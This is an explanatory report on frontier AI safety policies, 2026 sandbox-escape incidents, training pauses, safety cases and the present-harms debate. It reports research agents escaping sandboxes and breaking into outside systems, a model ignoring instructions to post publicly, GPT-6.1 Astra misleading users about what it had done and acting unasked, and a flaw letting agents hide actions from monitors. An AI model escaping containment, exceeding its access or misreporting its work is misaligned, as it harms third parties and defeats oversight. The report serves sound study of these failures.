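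At the upper threshold, the concern shifts from amateurs to experts. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI fears that a single attack at this level could kill millions, whereas its concern at the High threshold is that attacks with known agents will become more likely and more frequent. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists with the necessary skills. The weapon they were developing would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

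Each company also has to choose what to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, uses a world with only the best models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, small increases from one model to the next can't add up to a large one unnoticed. However, the comparison becomes less realistic over time. If anyone can download a model that beats the tools of 2021, a new model may cross the threshold without giving attackers anything they couldn't already get. Safeguards on the new model would then achieve less than the threshold implies.

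The companies' plans differ sharply at the upper threshold. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to succeed. But it does not promise to meet its industry recommendations if competitors ignore them.

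A company can act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice makes thresholds more protective than their wording suggests and explains the precautions that several developers took in 2025.

Companies can use the same name for different levels of risk, so a deployer can't assume that "below Critical" means the same thing in two companies' reports. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon. OpenAI's Critical level covers known weapons only if the model can complete the process by itself.

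### Twelve policies side by side

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve policies it found and recorded which of nine elements each one contained. The last column below is derived from METR's lists.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
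| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

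The five steps work only if a policy has several of these elements together. A threshold achieves little if nothing stops when a model crosses it, or if weak tests make the model look less capable than it is. Only the policies of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, six of the twelve, had thresholds, conditions for halting both development and deployment, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Even this count slightly overstates the strength of the policies, because METR counted an element as present whether the policy covered it in a vague sentence or a detailed rule.

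METR found that the most common threat models in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. The policies differ more on harm that a model might do without a malicious user. Google DeepMind sets thresholds for misalignment, and Naver and xAI list loss of control, while Meta and G42 cover only weapons and cyberattacks.

Cohere and NVIDIA are closer than the other companies to the view that safety depends on use. Cohere's policy covers malware, the sexual exploitation of children, illegal discrimination and insecure code. NVIDIA's includes weapons and cyberattacks but also large-scale unlawful discrimination, and it assesses risk by a system's intended use and how independently it acts, as well as by its capabilities. This focus on use may be why neither company has capability thresholds. A threshold for discrimination would make little sense, since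 a very simple program can reject job applicants unfairly and a more capable one will not necessarily be worse.

None of the twelve companies is from mainland China, so METR's counts describe only part of the frontier.

### Revisions since December 2025

METR's entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised the new policy four more times by July. The new policy drops the earlier pledge to pause, so METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development may now be too high.

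Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on several developers, so if a careful one stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. Anthropic thus partly concedes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that restricting the leading models gains little time before others catch up, but it concludes that the industry needs common rules.

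Its industry recommendations also no longer rely on AI Safety Levels, a tiered set of predefined protections. Instead, a developer that crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that its system is safe, using whatever evidence suits the case. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it gives its own assessment of the overall level of risk. It also publishes roadmaps of planned safety work and grades itself against them.

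OpenAI's revision is taking longer. The company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and it had begun to suspect that its new model Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. In the post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

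No new version appears to have come out by the end of November. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra Critical on 1 September under the existing framework, making it the first model with that designation. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to set down its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. OpenAI has thus changed its practices faster than the policy that outsiders would use to judge it.

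### Vague thresholds and missing probabilities

Critics complain most often that nobody outside a company can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. The definitions depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "highly dangerous". Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmless practice task without a model and 15% complete it with one. One company could call this meaningful help and another could call it minor without either breaking its policy.

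*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the framework's 2025 version, praised it for connecting tests to safeguards more clearly than before. But the review found that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and it concluded that the framework committed OpenAI to little.

The rule for stopping was also unclear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller training runs continued. Whether the commitment to "halt further development" required more depends on what counts as development and whether suspecting that a model is Critical is enough to trigger the rule.

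The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that evaluates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Each score comes with a supporting quotation and the reasons for it.

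Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues say a company should state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and use it to set paired thresholds for danger and safeguards. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness.

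Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer accepts a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and estimates that 20 groups a year will seriously attempt such an attack. The model can then add no more than about one in 200,000 to each group's chance of success. The developer can ask whether its safeguards keep the added risk within that limit, and an outsider can challenge the estimate of 20 groups. If there are really 200, the limit falls to one in two million.

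Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, so a score of 34% does not measure how safe a company is. They acknowledge that they judged whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their standard comes from an earlier proposal by a team led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. A different team could reasonably have chosen other criteria or weights. The low marks on risk tolerance are easier to trust than the totals, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

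### Why developers don't give numbers

Developers reply that the science does not yet support such precision. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on what safeguards it will then need. It prefers to ask for a strong argument when the time comes. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and would like third parties to judge.

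OpenAI goes a little further in its governance framework, saying it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the part on accepting risk refers to "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins" without giving a maximum probability, so readers can't tell what result would stop a release.

The invented example partly supports the developers. Nobody knows whether 20 groups will try or 200, and no practical test could detect a change of one in 200,000 in the chance of success. Publishing such a figure might give people false confidence in it. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. Publishing a rough range with its assumptions would at least let outsiders see which assumption matters most.

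Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore do much better by copying their competitors. A company using all the best practices would still score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which fits the developers' claim that the methods are immature. That excuse seems weaker for governance, since naming the person who can veto a release requires no new science. There the company would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

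Developers also set numerical thresholds for one risk, AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. If a normal year of research has the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine, a year at double the rate would have the same effect as multiplying it by 81. Anthropic also has to judge whether automation plausibly explains much of the increase, so its threshold isn't purely numerical. These thresholds measure speed rather than the probability of harm, but they give outsiders specific figures to debate. Numerical thresholds are probably easier to set for this risk than for terrorism because companies have records of their own research but not of terrorists' plans.

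### Dangers that a company does not foresee

Even with clearer thresholds, a company would still have to foresee the dangers itself. Most of the frameworks list known dangers and include tests for them, but scored near zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet.

A company can also recognise a danger but underestimate the model's capability. OpenAI already tracked cyberattacks as a risk when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but Constantin reports that its monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A basic weakness of tying safeguards to capability is that a developer who misjudges the capability may also leave out the safeguards.

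OpenAI has since suggested a different kind of threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building anything more powerful. The initial limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested several tests for comparing models, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text.

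Perplexity does not specifically measure a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking. That could be an advantage, because a developer would not have to identify a danger before preparing for it. But relying on perplexity could also hold back a model whose extra ability was harmless, and companies would still have to agree on how reliable the monitoring must be.

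## The view that safety begins during training and internal use

Frontier safety frameworks mainly govern when a developer may release a model to customers. People who hold the third view think controls at that point can come too late, because a model may already act on computers outside the company while its developer is training it, testing it or letting staff use it. They want developers to justify training, testing and internal use in advance, as they would justify a release.

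### Why waiting for the release decision is risky

Agents learn to do long tasks by practising them, so a developer has to give them tools and somewhere to run code. It then rewards them for finishing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what this can lead to. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but a new model built to work alone for long periods often kept trying. It sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, a closed environment for running software that the developer does not yet trust.

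Models at this stage also lack some of the protections that customers' versions have. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often test variants without the usual refusals. There is a good reason for this, because someone who stole the model could remove the refusals too. But the frameworks depend on dangerous-capability evaluations, and these can then involve giving a hacking task to a very capable model with little to restrain it, which is how the most serious incident of 2026 began.

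Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. For other businesses, that makes it an unusual supplier risk. A bank can choose its model, test it and negotiate a contract, but those precautions wouldn't help a company attacked by somebody else's model during a test, because the company may have no dealings with the developer.

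Internal use brings different dangers. Employees connect models to source code and internal messages, and developers increasingly use models to build the next ones. Transformer reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes over 80% of the company's code. Such a model could distort the experiments its developer uses to judge whether a later model is safe. Transformer says this would more likely come from a model trying too hard to follow instructions than from malice. The distortion would be hard to notice because researchers don't know the right answer beforehand. An employee could also misuse or steal a model that has few restrictions.

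### The incidents of 2026

On 4 July, an internal software service at OpenAI became unstable and stopped, and the company began a security response the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Agents in a hacking test had escaped their sandbox. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day and published its full report on 26 August.

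The public therefore learned who was responsible fairly quickly, within about ten days of the attack. But the victim disclosed it first, and OpenAI had been responding to a security problem of its own for six days before the attack began. If OpenAI's staff had traced the outage to the agents in that time, they might have prevented what followed.

The agents also compromised four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* (2026) reports that the agents reached private data at Hugging Face. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Afterwards OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, cut back standing permissions and extended its monitoring. It also began reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had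 told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these actions may have been trivial, but the July attack was clearly not the only time that OpenAI's agents had acted on other people's systems.

An earlier incident did less damage but took longer to be disclosed. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method and later used it. Transformer calculates that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to disclose the incident, and meanwhile celebrated the same model's success in mathematics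 without mentioning any misbehaviour.

OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. These results are encouraging, but the set of sessions was small and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards.

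Anthropic found its breaches by looking back at earlier tests. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic announced them after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, so the public may have waited more than three months to hear about the first breach. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

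In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. In one case, a model in training took data from a government statistics site without authorisation, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought it would not have counted as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. How soon outsiders learn of such an event therefore depends largely on whether the developer looks for it and chooses to disclose it.

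### The pauses from July to September

Companies and newspapers used "pause" to mean different things. Some pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Others stopped particular tests or kept staff from running a model with tools.

| When | Company | Work that stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the breach | OpenAI | Running frontier models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Gradually, after checks on each type of work |
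| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its new model Astra that fell short of stricter controls | As each piece of work met the standard |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the two weeks, except for the largest planned run, which waited until 28 August |
| Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | After several weeks |
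| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |

During the August pause, OpenAI used smaller training runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. Anthropic at first contrasted itself with OpenAI, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a partial halt of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

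The broadest pause came in September, after an agent in a training run gained limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused the rest of the work. It also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training was already penalising the behaviour correctly, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports.

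During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI said the teams found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That statement doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without live internet access, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

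No company has put a total price on these measures. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives the only firm figure, reporting that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. If a group of agents costs $100,000 to run, monitoring them would cost about another $20,000. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster, when the increase applies only to monitored work. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost directly to customers. It also moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to improving security in August, according to a single source in Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de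 propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at long tasks, but it misled users about what it had done more often than the previous version, started work without asking and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't fully meet the company's bar, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

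In this case, a conventional release decision kept the model from customers. But OpenAI plans to use the model's base for further reinforcement learning and for new models, so anyone worried about training and internal use would still want to know how OpenAI controls that work.

### What a safety case is

OpenAI's main answer is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The idea comes from industries where a single failure can kill many people. Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale. The standard site licence now requires operators to produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to identify the limits within which the case holds. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must show that catastrophic failures are extremely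 improbable. Regulators usually take this to mean that each type of failure should occur less than once in a billion flying hours.

In both industries the company has to prove that its system is safe, and a regulator can refuse permission. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its guidelines ask developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and use a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover release or use by staff.

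A safety case for one six-week training run might look like this. The example and its figures are invented.

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The run will not harm anyone outside the company. |
| Argument | An agent can cause such harm only if it tries to leave its sandbox, finds a way out and acts before staff stop it. |
| Evidence | Records of earlier runs, attacks on the sandbox by other agents, and drills in stopping a run. |
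| Conditions | The case lapses if an agent reaches the internet, if attempts to leave exceed the forecast, if monitoring fails, or if the model becomes much more capable than the version that tested the sandbox. |

Suppose the run contains 10 million practice tasks, and an agent tries to leave the sandbox in one of every 100,000. The developer should expect 100 attempts. Suppose also that the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the sandbox has a gap the model can find, and that its monitor catches 90% of escapes. If staff stop the whole run at the first alarm, an escape can go unnoticed only if there is a gap and the monitor misses the first agent through it. The chance of that is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

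If the run continues after the alarm, other agents will probably find the same gap. If all 100 attempts succeed, the monitor will miss about ten of them, so an unnoticed escape becomes almost certain whenever a gap exists. The overall chance of an unnoticed escape rises tenfold, to about 5%, although neither the sandbox nor the monitor has got worse. The 5% estimate for a gap is little more than an informed guess, but writing out the argument shows why the developer should practise stopping runs.

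OpenAI had a safety case for the run that went wrong in September. According to Business Standard, the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, but this run continued well past that limit.

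### OpenAI's three stages

*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November document, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The safety review between stages covers both the model and its safeguards.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation, with no live internet access during training. It does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's three reasons for being strictest at this stage: the model has not finished its safety training, nobody looks at most of its actions individually, and research can involve far more agents than ordinary use does, with 10,000 working together on one mathematical problem.

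OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The system would have saved very little time in September, because people spent most of the delay deciding whether to stop. It should help more if OpenAI has also settled who makes that decision.

Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can follow its actions. It also replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Employees can then use the model in their jobs, where it may have access to the internet, internal chat, source code and the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Isolation no longer provides most of the protection, so the company depends more on the model's alignment, on filters meant to block help with cyberattacks and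 biological weapons, and on monitoring for leaks of confidential data.

External deployment brings many more users, including some who want to cause harm. OpenAI adds tests, publishes a system card (its report on the model's abilities and safeguards) and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release, it also investigates suspicious accounts, which can reveal misuse spread across several accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach.

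The reviews are less clearly defined than the stages. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, but doesn't specify when the group must do so or what result would keep a model in the research stage.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle internal use

Google DeepMind originally reviewed safety cases before releasing models that had reached certain capability thresholds. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The rule doesn't require a review for models below those thresholds, whereas OpenAI describes a review each time a model moves to a new stage.

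Anthropic's policy relies more on its Risk Reports than on a fixed series of stages for each model. A broad report can cover dangers that arise from several models working together. It is less useful for day-to-day decisions, such as whether to give a new model access to the company's source code.

A rule that starts with internal deployment could easily have missed the model mainly responsible for the July breach if it applied only to wide use by staff, or only above a threshold. OpenAI was testing the model when it escaped and had underestimated its abilities. It was a research model, similar in scale to the existing GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release. Of the approaches described here, OpenAI's rules for the research stage, written after the breach, address this situation most directly.

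### Companies that judge their own safety cases

A developer that writes its own safety case and then judges whether it is good enough has a reason to be generous. This has gone badly in older industries. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had written the aircraft's safety case, and an independent adviser had endorsed it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the case full of errors. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

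OpenAI has been under similar pressure. Months before the July breach, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report based on internal messages. A safety case would have forced somebody to write down that monitoring was missing, but it would not have made those executives take the problem seriously. Who remains at OpenAI to judge safety is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

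Supporters can answer that even a biased case gives outsiders something specific to check. OpenAI's September case named the assumption that failed, so nobody could argue that the case was still valid. Outside checks also find problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its models during training and internal use, though Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

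These replies seem right but incomplete. The Nimrod's independent adviser endorsed a bad safety case, so outside review alone is not enough. Reviewers need time, access to the evidence and some way to enforce a refusal. Nuclear and aviation regulators can withhold a licence, while OpenAI's reviewers can only publish or advise.

### Whether the delays are worth it

Stricter safety requirements for training runs slow research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not continue their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Safety researchers lose time too, because they need the same models and computers. OpenAI tried to limit this delay by moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first.

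The delays have been short so far, at least at OpenAI, where the broadest pause lasted 11 days. That pause also helped other companies, because OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool widely used on the web, and its maintainers have since released a corrected version. But it is hard to judge from an 11-day pause after an incident how much a company would lose from a safety check that might hold a model back for six months.

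Another objection is that OpenAI was mostly to blame for its own problems. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the company seemed to have had very bad security and careless training practices. If so, ordinary security might achieve most of what the safety cases are meant to achieve, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. But Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. OpenAI has reported the most incidents, and experts told the newspaper that these were the most troubling. However, OpenAI has also searched its records widely since July, and a developer that has not will have less to report.

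## The case for putting present harms first

In September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still dealing with the break-ins, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and warned that AI could endanger humanity. Some critics thought they were changing the subject. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms that AI already causes. She noted that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

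### The position and its holders

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the letter in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with a few of its proposals, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but complained that it focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already happening, which they said included exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and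 hold them responsible for what their products produce.

That summer, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and dismissed "fearmongering narratives", according to Price and Connelly's critical reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023).

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, has made the argument most persistently. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) opens with a chapter called "AI's False Gods". One section, *The AGI Mythology*, argues that people who promote AI and people who warn of extinction both help to sustain the idea of a supremely capable machine. According to the institute's *Press* page, Kate Brennan called in October 2026 for less discussion of abstract risk and more of the harm that companies are doing, and in November Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist,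 separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

Some who put present harms first still want attention paid to future risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, says it takes long-term risks seriously. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends spending most time and energy on urgent risks while still studying the existential one. If a company made present harms its only priority rather than its first, it might have no one working on severe future risks.

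Supporters give four main reasons: present harms are certain, identifiable people suffer them, companies can fix them now, and talk of catastrophe benefits the companies that sell AI.

### How certain the harms are

AI systems already hurt people. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

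The database depends on people noticing a harm, connecting it with AI and reporting it. Human editors then decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. Stanford HAI considers the records reliable but says they favour English-language media and highly visible cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

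Both counts therefore measure reporting as well as harm. Suppose AI harmed 10,000 people in both years, but the share of cases that reached the database rose from 2.3% to 3.6%. The count would rise by more than half without any increase in harm. This could happen because a newspaper assigned a reporter to cover AI. The count also gives a scam with thousands of victims the same weight as one offensive reply, and it doesn't show how much more people used AI in 2025.

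The same Stanford report includes a survey of businesses, in which the share reporting any AI incident was instead flat, at 8% in both years. Among those that did report incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Problems may be concentrating in companies that use AI heavily, or those companies may have become better at noticing them.

These harms certainly exist, but it is much less certain how common they are or how fast they are growing. Being certain that a harm exists also doesn't settle which risk a company should deal with first. Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that the priority should be to work out which harms are most likely. But risk also depends on how severe a harm would be. If a boiler-repair company ranked its chatbot's errors by likelihood alone, it would fix a wrong call-out fee before bad advice about gas, which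 is less likely but more dangerous.

Some of what critics called speculative has also started to happen. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists break-ins by AI agents in 2026, including one at RubyGems, a code repository that software companies rely on. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they had victims, so they count as present harms.

### Who is harmed, and who gets a say

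The DAIR statement says AI is already harming people, including immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what models produce. It argues that these people should have a say in decisions about AI. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

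One practical reason to listen to people who have suffered a harm is that they can explain how it happened, which a developer's staff may never have imagined. Bender has complained that news coverage treats people inside the industry as the experts and puts its critics in a "sceptics box", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Being identifiable gives a victim a claim to an apology or compensation, but it doesn't make their life worth more than that of someone harmed in five years. Many present victims also never come forward, such as the job applicant whom a model ranks slightly too low. The argument that present victims can be identified therefore works best as a reason to look for them.

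### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are now the best-known example of a present harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They accuse the company of designing a defective product, putting profits before child safety and failing to warn parents of known dangers, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged their son and gave him detailed instructions.

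In *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, Orlins sides with Adam's family and reports figures from their complaint. His parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued anyway.

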